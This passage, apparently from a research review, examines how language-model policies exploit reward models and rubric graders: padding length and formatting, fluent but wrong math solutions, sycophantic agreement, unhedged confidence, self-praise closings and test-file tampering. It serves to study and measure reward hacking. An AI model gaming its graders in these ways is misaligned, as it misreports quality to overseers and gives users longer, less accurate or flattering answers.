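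Five reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, where guessing would score 50%. On the code pairs, four of them scored exactly 50%. Newer reward models do better, but they still score lower on JudgeBench than on RewardBench. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that an 8-billion-parameter model from the second Skywork-Reward series scored 94.0% on their RewardBench sample and 71.1% on JudgeBench.

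A low score on JudgeBench does not necessarily mean that a reward model is easy to fool in conversation. Tan and colleagues had several language models solve the questions themselves. Each model's overall accuracy at solving was close to its accuracy at judging, except for one model that judged better than it solved. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly. Spotting a subtle mistake in a proof seems to require similar ability to writing the proof.

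Li and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested JEV, a fast judge that returns a verdict with no reasoning. It came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality and safety, where it could judge from the text alone, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, math and logic puzzles, where it had to work out the verdict. Some reward models probably have the same strengths and weaknesses, and a math test would overstate their risk in chat. Neither study optimized a policy against the judges, so both measure the judges' ordinary mistakes but not how far a policy could exploit them.

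### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

A reward can fail because the grader misapplies a sound criterion, or because the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study at Scale AI. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. This kind of reward is more explicit than the score of a reward model trained on comparisons, so it is easier to see where it goes wrong.

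The team ran the training in both subjects with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel and never supplied the training reward. Before training, the weak grader matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader matched it on 92% in each subject.

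To measure grader error, the team looked at the criteria on which an answer had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If an answer gains credit on ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, were consistent with the panel's findings. The medical policy trained with the weak grader improved its HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward stayed high.

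The graders made a few recurring kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer merely implied, or accepted something on the right topic that was not what the criterion required. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because a test in a single subject could reveal a weakness that recurs across subjects and graders.

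Missing criteria caused a different problem, which the better grader did not solve. The team asked the panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original policy, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges without a rubric also rated five aspects of each answer and its overall quality, on scales from 1 to 7:

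| Aspect | Original policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The team did not retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics, so the link between the rubrics and the longer answers is a correlation.

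HealthBench did not detect this failure. With the strong grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose by nearly half, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions 0.24 points lower overall than the original policy's. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, and 76% of its weight rewards answers for including something, so it largely has the same omission.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The judges without a rubric were language models instructed to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction is sensible in medicine, but it tilts the comparison against the trained policy. Human readers without it might have rated the longer answers higher. The team also ran each training configuration only once.

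*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a general reason to expect harm from missing criteria. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model value as depending on several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a reward that covers only some of them. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower a missing attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that earns reward. In a chat answer, the limited resource might be the reader's attention. Each extra fact earns credit under the rubric, so if nothing in the rubric protects conciseness, adding facts keeps raising the reward. Real training runs stop long before this limit, so the theorem predicts the direction of the drift but not its size.

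Math offers little opportunity to study this failure, because its check covers nearly the whole goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, rates the gap between the check and the goal as low for math and low to medium for code, where weak tests can let bad programs through. *Countdown-Code* (2026) goes further, saying that in math the two coincide so closely that no loophole remains. This holds only when the goal is a correct result. A student who wants to understand the method also needs a clear explanation, and comparing final numbers doesn't test for that. Even a reward that includes every attribute people care about can lead to catastrophic results under conditions described in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026).

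Evaluating a reward model with a math checker mostly measures how well the model applies a standard that leaves little out. Mistakes in applying that standard correspond to grader error in the Scale AI study. A reward model with a low γ in math might resemble the study's strong grader, which made relatively few mistakes and still pushed the medical policy toward long, less accurate answers.

Researchers can deliberately build an omission into a checkable task. Countdown-Code does this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy works with a solution file and a test file. The policy is rewarded when the test passes, so it can get the reward by tampering with the test, while a separate calculation checks whether the solution is correct. A similar experiment for reward models could use program comparisons that ignore running time, then measure how much slower the programs become as optimization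 increases.

Such an experiment could show whether a fix limits the damage from a known omission, which bears on the method claim. It could not reveal what a particular chat reward model leaves out, because the experimenter has to choose the missing criterion in advance and needs a program that can measure it. The omissions that matter in conversation may be ones nobody has thought to list.

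## Length, formatting and fluent style

Long, neatly formatted answers are the most familiar way to exploit a reward model. Reward models also favor length and formatting in math and code, though people often treat this as a problem only in chat. The exploits are much easier to detect in math and code because length and formatting don't affect the gold-standard score there.

### Always choosing the longer answer

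Frick and colleagues used their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to score a rule that always chooses the longer answer. They tested it on two kinds of answer pairs. Some pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. In the other pairs, both answers came from the same language model, and a program had marked one correct and the other incorrect.

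| Answer pairs | Judge | How often the longer answer was the better one |
|---|---|---|
| All user prompts | Human votes | 59.8% |
| Users' coding prompts | Human votes | 61.4% |
| Users' math prompts | Human votes | 57.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer checker | 50% |
| MBPP-Plus (short Python exercises) | Unit tests | 31% |

The rule agreed with human votes more often than five of the 13 trained reward models did, including one with 340 billion parameters. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes, less than seven percentage points above the rule.

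On MATH, a response's length was unrelated to its correctness. On MBPP-Plus, always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Of the reward models and AI judges that Frick and colleagues tested, only Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B did better, at 74%. A good score on a code benchmark can therefore come partly from a preference for short programs, which probably wouldn't help in judging chat.

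In the table's two coding rows, people preferred the longer answer, but the shorter one did better on unit tests. The value of length therefore depends at least partly on how answers are judged, and a reward model trained on people's votes about code may learn a preference for length that test results contradict.

The comparison is confounded, however. The voters saw answers from two different language models, and stronger models may write more. The exercises also differ from what users ask. Frick and colleagues told the models to explain their code in comments because the programs were otherwise almost identical, but unit tests ignore comments. Comments alone would therefore bring the figure toward 50%, not down to 31%. Models that misunderstand an easy exercise may write more roundabout programs, but the paper doesn't test this.

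Picking the longest answer can become less accurate when there are more answers to choose from. Frick and colleagues had four language models write 32 answers per prompt on five benchmarks with checkable answers, including MATH and MBPP-Plus. With Llama-3-8B's answers, the longest-answer rule was right 44.8% of the time at its best sample size, but 31.7% of the time when it chose from all 32. With GPT-4o-mini's answers, its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 42.5%. Many of the trained reward models also did worse on MBPP-Plus as the number of answers grew.

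These are ordinary overoptimization curves, caused by a length exploit in tasks that a program can grade. If human votes were the gold standard in chat, the same exploit could well appear to improve the answers, at least for a while, because voters also tend to like longer answers.

### Style against substance

Comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one tests whether a reward model favors length over correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) is a benchmark built around such comparisons in chat, math, code and safety. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence.

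For math and code, the team sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer. Human annotators confirmed that the original was right and the altered version was wrong. This gave 529 math prompts, 228 code prompts and 183 chat prompts.

The team then prepared three versions of every answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Length and Markdown are also the features that Chatbot Arena adjusts for in its style-controlled rankings. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

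| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the cells where the correct answer is more elaborate, and hard accuracy covers the cells where the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that always favored the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. One that always favored the plainer answer would score 0%, about 50% and 100%, so high hard accuracy alone doesn't show that a reward model detects errors.

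The table gives hard accuracy for the five reward models with the best overall scores, and for two others whose results are informative.

| Reward model | Chat, % | Math, % | Code, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1 | 43.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 39.3 | 48.3 | 27.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 23.7 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
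| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 20.0 | 67.0 | 22.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 80.3 | 60.0 | 42.5 |
| Average of all 36 | 31.5 | 42.2 | 34.4 |

Averages below 50% mean that style usually outweighed substance, in math and code as well as in chat. This is the clearest evidence that checkable tasks have the problem too. The reward model with the best overall score picked the wrong solution in more than 70% of the hard math comparisons, though it got 66% right when the two solutions had the same style.

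Differences in style reduced accuracy more in chat than in math. On average, the reward models recognized the correct chat answer 68% of the time when styles matched and 31% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. In math, accuracy fell from 57% to 42%. But the benchmark's length differences are also larger in chat, so the larger drop doesn't by itself show that reward models are more easily swayed by style there. Wrong chat answers with Markdown average 489 tokens, about twelve times as many as the concise correct answers, which average 40. The ratio is a little over two in math (720 against 319 tokens) and about 1.3 in code. Levels of hard accuracy therefore aren't comparable across the three subjects, but one can still ask whether the same reward models do well in each.

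The chat labels are also somewhat doubtful. A 489-token answer with one small mistake may help a reader more than a single correct sentence, but RM-Bench counts every preference for the longer answer as an error. This objection is weaker in math, where a mistake usually ruins the result the user asked for.

### Whether resistance to style carries over

Across the 36 reward models in Liu and colleagues' detailed results, hard accuracy in math has a correlation of 0.40 with hard accuracy in chat (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.65). Reward models that are less affected by style in math tend to be less affected by it in chat, but math results account for only about 16% of the variation in chat results.

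Four of the 36 reward models had higher accuracy on hard chat comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests a preference for plain answers. Without these four models, the correlation falls to 0.21 and its interval includes zero. Two other measures help explain the result. The style gap, easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, is positive for reward models that favor elaborate answers and negative for those that favor plain ones. Normal accuracy measures whether a reward model can spot the error when style doesn't help.

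| Correlation between math and chat | All 36 reward models (95% interval) | Without the four (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard accuracy | 0.40 (0.09 to 0.65) | 0.21 (−0.15 to 0.52) |
| Style gap | 0.53 (0.25 to 0.73) | 0.37 (0.02 to 0.64) |
| Normal accuracy | 0.52 (0.23 to 0.73) | 0.62 (0.34 to 0.80) |

Bias toward elaborate answers seems to carry over moderately from math and code to chat, and so does the ability to detect errors. Accuracy on hard comparisons depends on both, so different combinations can produce the same score. SOLAR, a chat model whose own probabilities serve as the reward, scored about 80% on both normal and hard chat comparisons, so it probably detected the errors. SteerLM-70B scored 69% on hard chat comparisons but only 41% on easy ones, so much of its apparent robustness came from a bias against elaborate answers.

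Sampling noise explains little of the weak correlation. With 183 chat prompts, each hard accuracy has a standard error of at most about 4 points, while the scores range from 11% to 80%. The reward models also aren't independent, which is a more serious problem. Thirteen of them belong to the Tülu family from the Allen Institute for AI, and several others share a developer or training data, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

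Code is a useful comparison because a program can check answers in code as well as in math. Hard accuracy in code correlates at 0.64 with hard accuracy in math and at 0.51 with hard accuracy in chat. The higher correlation with math fits the natural expectation that resistance carries over better between two checkable subjects, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to confirm it.

Some reward models depart widely from the overall trend. InternLM2-20B had the highest hard accuracy in math of all 36 models, 67.4%, but scored 23.7% in chat. That means it rated a more elaborate wrong answer above a plainer correct one about three times in four in chat.

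One set of Tülu models comes closer to a controlled experiment. It has four reward models with 13 billion parameters each, and each was trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes favored elaborate answers almost equally in chat and math, with hard accuracies of 12.6% and 13.9%. The model trained on Nectar, a dataset of ranked chat answers, had a hard accuracy of 15.9% in chat and 63.6% in math, but its easy accuracy fell from 74.5% in chat to 32.1% in math. Its normal accuracy was about 48% in both subjects, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones in either. It favored elaborate answers in chat and plain ones in math, so its higher hard accuracy in math doesn't show that it was resistant to style.

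The Tülu developers had already used PPO to train a policy against each of these four reward models. Liu and colleagues compared the four policies' results on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated chat benchmark, with and without an adjustment for style. The policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat lost less from the adjustment. Four policies is a very small sample, but the result does connect RM-Bench's chat scores to the effects of optimization in chat. The Nectar model ranked first of the four on hard accuracy in math but third on hard accuracy in chat.

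Human votes provide another check that doesn't depend on errors deliberately inserted by GPT-4o. In Frick and colleagues' data, when voters preferred the shorter answer, the 13 trained reward models agreed with them between 38.6% and 62.7% of the time, and five agreed less than half the time. The correlation between this agreement rate and how well the models separated correct from incorrect MATH solutions is 0.38, close to the RM-Bench result for hard accuracy. With so few models, though, the 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.77.

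RM-Bench's evidence is relevant to the ranking claim for only a narrow part of chat. Liu and colleagues removed prompts unrelated to factual knowledge, so the chat comparisons test whether a reward model prefers a true answer to a false one. They don't cover advice, drafts or jokes, where researchers can't define the better answer by inserting a factual error into the other. The comparisons are also fixed, and all the wrong answers to a prompt contain the same mistake, which was a weakness in Kim and colleagues' math tests.

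### How a few hundred comparisons create a preference

A reward model can learn a strong bias toward formatting from very little data, which may help explain why this bias differs so much between subjects. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 70,000 comparisons after removing those that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few comparisons in which both answers had the same content but the preferred one had extra formatting.

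The team measured the effect with 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model should choose the formatted answer about half the time. The original reward model chose bold text in 57.5% of pairs and lists in 51%. When biased examples made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 comparisons, these figures rose to 88% and 77.5%. For lists, only 0.14%, or about 100 comparisons, was enough to reach 71.5%.

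When the share of biased examples rose from 0.14% to 1.4%, the preference for lists grew by only 8 more points, while the preference for bold text grew slowly at first and then jumped between 0.35% and 0.7%. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the large changes are not noise.

Popular reward models have similarly uneven formatting biases. ArmoRM chose bold text in 98% of pairs but had almost no preference for or against lists. OffsetBias, made by training an earlier reward model on data designed to remove biases, chose bold text in 77.5% of pairs, down from 95.5% for the earlier model, but it chose lists more often, in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5%. A test that covers only one kind of formatting can therefore miss a strong bias toward another.

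People share some of these preferences, but more weakly. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text. When GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Better content in the formatted answers may explain part of these differences, but GPT-4 Turbo also chose the bold version 89.5% of the time on the 200 pairs that differed only in formatting. In a chat experiment that uses such a judge as its gold standard, extra bold text would count as better quality.

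Zhang and colleagues argue that rewarding bold text and lists can be an error even if readers like them. A policy can change formatting much more easily than content, so optimization increases formatting first and most. They trained policies on the biased reward models, starting from a Llama model that already used bold text and lists heavily, and the training increased both. As with length, optimization can increase a feature beyond the amount readers like.

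The experiment did not include math, so it doesn't show whether a bias toward lists learned from chat comparisons also affects the scoring of math solutions. It does show that two reward models with nearly the same math training could easily differ in chat. A few hundred comparisons in a dataset of tens of thousands would be enough to cause this, and a developer might not notice them.

### Fluent reasoning in math

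In math, polished style is the careful tone of a worked solution. *Reward Under Attack* tested whether process reward models, which grade each step, respond to that tone or to the logic. The researchers had GPT-4o reword existing solutions without changing the argument, or corrupt the argument without changing the style much. They then compared the scores before and after the edits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

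| Change to the solution or question | Qwen 7B, average change in score | Skywork 7B, average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

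Rewording hardly changed the scores, and neither grader rewarded extra length. These results are impressive by the standards of RM-Bench. The graders were much less reliable at judging logic. Skywork deducted only 0.15 points on average for a false assumption, and Qwen deducted a third of a point when the solution answered a different question.

The paper concludes that such graders detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. The prose was unchanged, so a grader that responded only to fluency would not have lowered its score. The averages support the weaker conclusion that each grader catches some kinds of corruption and misses others.

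Training a policy on the scores exposed a weakness that the rewording test had not. In the Qwen run, the policy stopped doing any math. The researchers also trained a policy against a smaller Skywork grader with 1.5 billion parameters. This second policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 as it learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, while its accuracy on AIME competition problems never went above 4%.

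The team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to a new set of problems and scored them again to find out how much of the gain came from style. The original policy had averaged 0.246 and the trained policy 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%, disappeared when the wording changed and the mathematical content stayed the same. Accuracy was too low for the other 57% to have come mainly from correct answers.

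Rewording changed scores by a few hundredths of a point before training and by 0.169 after it. Part of the difference may come from the size of the grader, because the researchers ran the first test on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the second on the smaller one. Automated searches for text that inflates the score also worked far better against the small grader than against the larger ones. But training pushes a policy toward whatever wording the grader overrates, and ordinary paraphrases of existing solutions may never include that wording. A reward model can therefore pass a style-invariance test on such paraphrases and still be exploitable through style.

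The accuracy check made the failure obvious, because the policy's reward was above 0.8 while almost none of its answers were correct. In chat, answers with the same confident structure and weak content could win votes. Researchers could still apply the rephrasing step to chat policies, since it doesn't depend on a checker. They would rewrite the answers in plain prose and measure how much of the reward gain disappears. The result would be harder to interpret, because a plainer chat answer may also be a little worse to read.

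## Sycophancy, confidence and other appeals to the judge

Some exploits appeal to whoever judges the answer. A policy can agree with the user, hide its doubts or praise its own work. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also counts agreement with views that the user only implies, for instance by asking a question that assumes a false claim is true.

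A standard math or coding prompt seldom invites sycophancy. "What is 18 − 12?" contains no opinion to agree with, and flattery has no effect on a program that compares the reply with 6. Flattery can, however, affect a language model that grades math. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often gave wrong solutions slightly higher scores when the solutions included persuasive remarks such as flattery.

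### A user's wrong answer in a math prompt

Adding a user's belief to a math prompt creates an opportunity for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model believes. Replying "5" is sycophantic, while "6" is correct disagreement. If the user had said 6, replying "6" would be genuine agreement, so agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong. The paper treats praise as a separate behavior. A reply can call the question insightful and still give the right answer, and a math checker will mark it correct with or without the compliment.

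Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer and 4 points for agreeing with the user. On the plain question, the agreement bonus never applies, so the reward model's γ is 0. On the altered question, the wrong answer "5" earns 4 points because it agrees with the user, while the correct answer "6" earns 3. If the policy answers "5" in one sample out of five, best-of-16 sampling returns the wrong answer 97% of the time.

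The damage also depends on how often the policy agrees to begin with. For a policy trained to the optimum under a KL penalty, Shapira and colleagues show that the agreement rate changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the initial rate and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. Z is the average over all answers, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If agreeing answers all score one point higher than correcting ones and β is 1, a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing 40% of the time. One that starts at 0.1% reaches only about 0.3%. A policy that is sure of its arithmetic would therefore hide the reward model's bias, and a useful test needs problems hard enough that the policy sometimes accepts the user's mistake.

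The team also measured the bias in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Most of the questions concerned trivia or common misconceptions, but 254 were algebra word problems from AQuA. In those prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. The rates were similar across question sources.

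Under best-of-n sampling, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, so the measured gap in scores predicted the direction of the change. The size of the gap is less certain, because the instructions that produced the two kinds of answer may also have changed their tone, which could have affected the scores.

### Five biases in five reward models

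*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five mostly newer reward models. Three are from the second Skywork-Reward series and were trained the same way from different language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. The Skywork Llama model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

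Four of the five bias measurements included math prompts. For length, the team used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and compared a wrong solution with a correct one, before and after rewriting the correct one to be much longer. For overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. For answer order, they moved the correct option among the four positions of a multiple-choice question. They measured the fifth bias, toward the style of particular language models, only on ordinary chat prompts, by testing whether the reward rose or fell as an answer became more typical of one language model than of nine others.

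| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one: original → longer, % | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one, % | Spread in accuracy across answer positions, points | Average strength of correlation with model style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 71.0 | 47.1 | 7.8 | 0.09 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 67.7 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 0.11 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 67.5 | 25.4 | 17.2 | 0.12 |
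| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2 → 56.2 | 35.1 | 10.8 | 0.08 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 → 83.7 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 0.10 |

The first three columns of figures come from math questions, and the spread is a standard deviation. For individual language models, the style correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, though they look small here.

In math, the four newer reward models penalized extra length. On RewardBench 2, which covers a much wider range of requests, their scores rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This doesn't prove a bias toward length, since longer answers there may be better, but the math result alone would suggest that these models give long answers lower scores in general.

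In math, all five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. The hedged correct answer won 33% of these comparisons on average, compared with 47% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When both answers were wrong, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged one higher in only 0.7% of math comparisons.

An ordinary math benchmark could easily miss a reward model's preference for confident answers, because few worked solutions begin by expressing doubt. In chat, an unqualified guess about a symptom or a legal deadline can mislead someone, even if a hedged version would have been useful.

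To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. The table shows how often it then switched to the user's wrong answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K (math), % | MMLU, % | PlausibleQA (factual questions), % | BigBench (mixed reasoning), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
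| Skywork Qwen 8B | 25.2 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 30.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 59.6 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 75.6 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 86.9 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 68.7 |

Four of the five switched most often in math. Math is therefore susceptible to sycophancy, but standard math prompts leave out what triggers it.

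Encouragingly, the five reward models also rank in the same order in math and on MMLU, and the rank correlations between math and the other two sets are 0.8 and 0.9. With five models, though, only a perfect match is significant at the 5% level, and three of the five share a training process. All four sets have answer keys, so the agreement shows that sycophancy carries over from math to other factual questions, but not whether it carries over to requests for advice or opinions.

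### What the correction removed

Fein and colleagues' correction works on a reward model's activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. For each bias, they collected texts with and without the relevant feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge, and averaged the activations of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. For an answer with activations h, they computed the score from

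h − (p·h)p

which has no component left in that direction. The method can remove a bias cleanly only if the reward model represents the feature along roughly one direction and uses that direction for little else.

Hedging met this condition fairly well. Before the correction, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the four question sets. After the correction, the average drop was about zero. The correction also narrowed the length gap in all five reward models, though not significantly in the Skywork Llama model. It reduced the effect of answer order in some of them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

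Sycophancy proved harder to remove. In math, the correction reduced the small Skywork model's switching rate from 59.6% to 42.2% but raised the Allen Institute model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7%. On MMLU, it lowered the Allen Institute model's rate from 50.0% to 36.2%. The correction also removed much of the useful agreement with users who were right. When the Allen Institute model had first chosen a wrong math answer and the user suggested the right one, it switched 96.3% of the time before the correction and 27.6% after. The team classed sensitivity to model style as similarly resistant to a simple correction.

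### Trading length for confidence

Fixing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and the Skywork Llama reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on chat prompts. In some runs, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that a correct answer carried higher stated confidence than a wrong one also dropped from 0.72 to 0.65, so the policy's confidence became a weaker sign of correctness.

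Training without the penalty changed none of these measures, so the penalty caused the changes. The team attributes them to the length penalty discouraging hedges, which take up words, and to the reward model already favoring confident answers. Shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy directly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The rate at which the policy changed its answer under user pressure did not change significantly.

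Accuracy on MMLU, where the policy picks from listed options, stayed the same. So of the two tests with answer keys, only one showed the damage. A math benchmark that records final answers but not the policy's stated confidence would also fail to show the change in confidence.

### Planting biases in a grader

These studies had to find biases that reward models already had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known ones and watched whether training would find them. In their environment, CHERRL, one language model grades an answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second checks for a planted feature. The reward is

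clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The main runs used α = 0.5, so the feature was worth half the full range of the clean score. The policy was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The team planted four preferences, one at a time, in two kinds of task. They counted exploitation as starting at the first training step where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

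| Planted preference | Instruction following: starting step | Health questions: starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings and warm closing remarks | not exploited | 68 |
| A rigid three-part structure | 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Most of these dates hardly depend on the thresholds, but the 12 results for the three-part structure range from step 301 to step 443. Exploitation usually spread quickly once it had started, but the structure spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to write. When asked for it directly, the policy produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

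Self-praise, in the form of closing remarks claiming that the answer met every requirement, appeared last in both tasks. Wang and colleagues link this to its poor fit with good answers. In the first 60 steps of the instruction-following run, the odds that a good answer contained self-praise were about half the odds for a poor one, while the odds of containing the planted words were about equal for both. Ordinary training toward better answers therefore made the planted words more common by accident, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus, but it did not make self-praise more common.

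Self-praise was still harmful despite its late start. On HealthBench, the policy trained on health questions with the clean score alone reached 47.4, while the one trained with the self-praise bonus reached 36.1, below its starting level of 42.8. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the corresponding scores were 33.3 and 23.7. The self-praise scores were the lowest of any planted preference. On the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, however, the instruction-following policy scored 10.5 with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 without it. With only one run of each kind, the two-point gap may be noise, but the chat benchmark showed no sign of the harm.

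Wang and colleagues planted no preference for verbosity, which appears only in the labels AI agents produced when asked to find exploitation in the training logs. Several agents blamed growing length in runs where the planted preference was for certain words or a warm tone. These labels are weak evidence that length was also being exploited. One agent attributed the exploitation in the self-praise run on health questions to length and dated its start about 300 steps too early.

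CHERRL included no math or code, but the two cases in which its policy failed to find a bias are directly relevant to transfer. The policy learned to exploit warm closing remarks in health answers but never in instruction following, even though the bonus was the same size. This is probably because such remarks were rare in the second task. The biased grader was exploitable in both tasks, but a researcher who had tested it only on instruction following would have seen no problem. Real biases are usually smaller than half the score range and come mixed together, so the step numbers are weak evidence of how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn to exploit them.

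### Whether detecting errors protects against flattery

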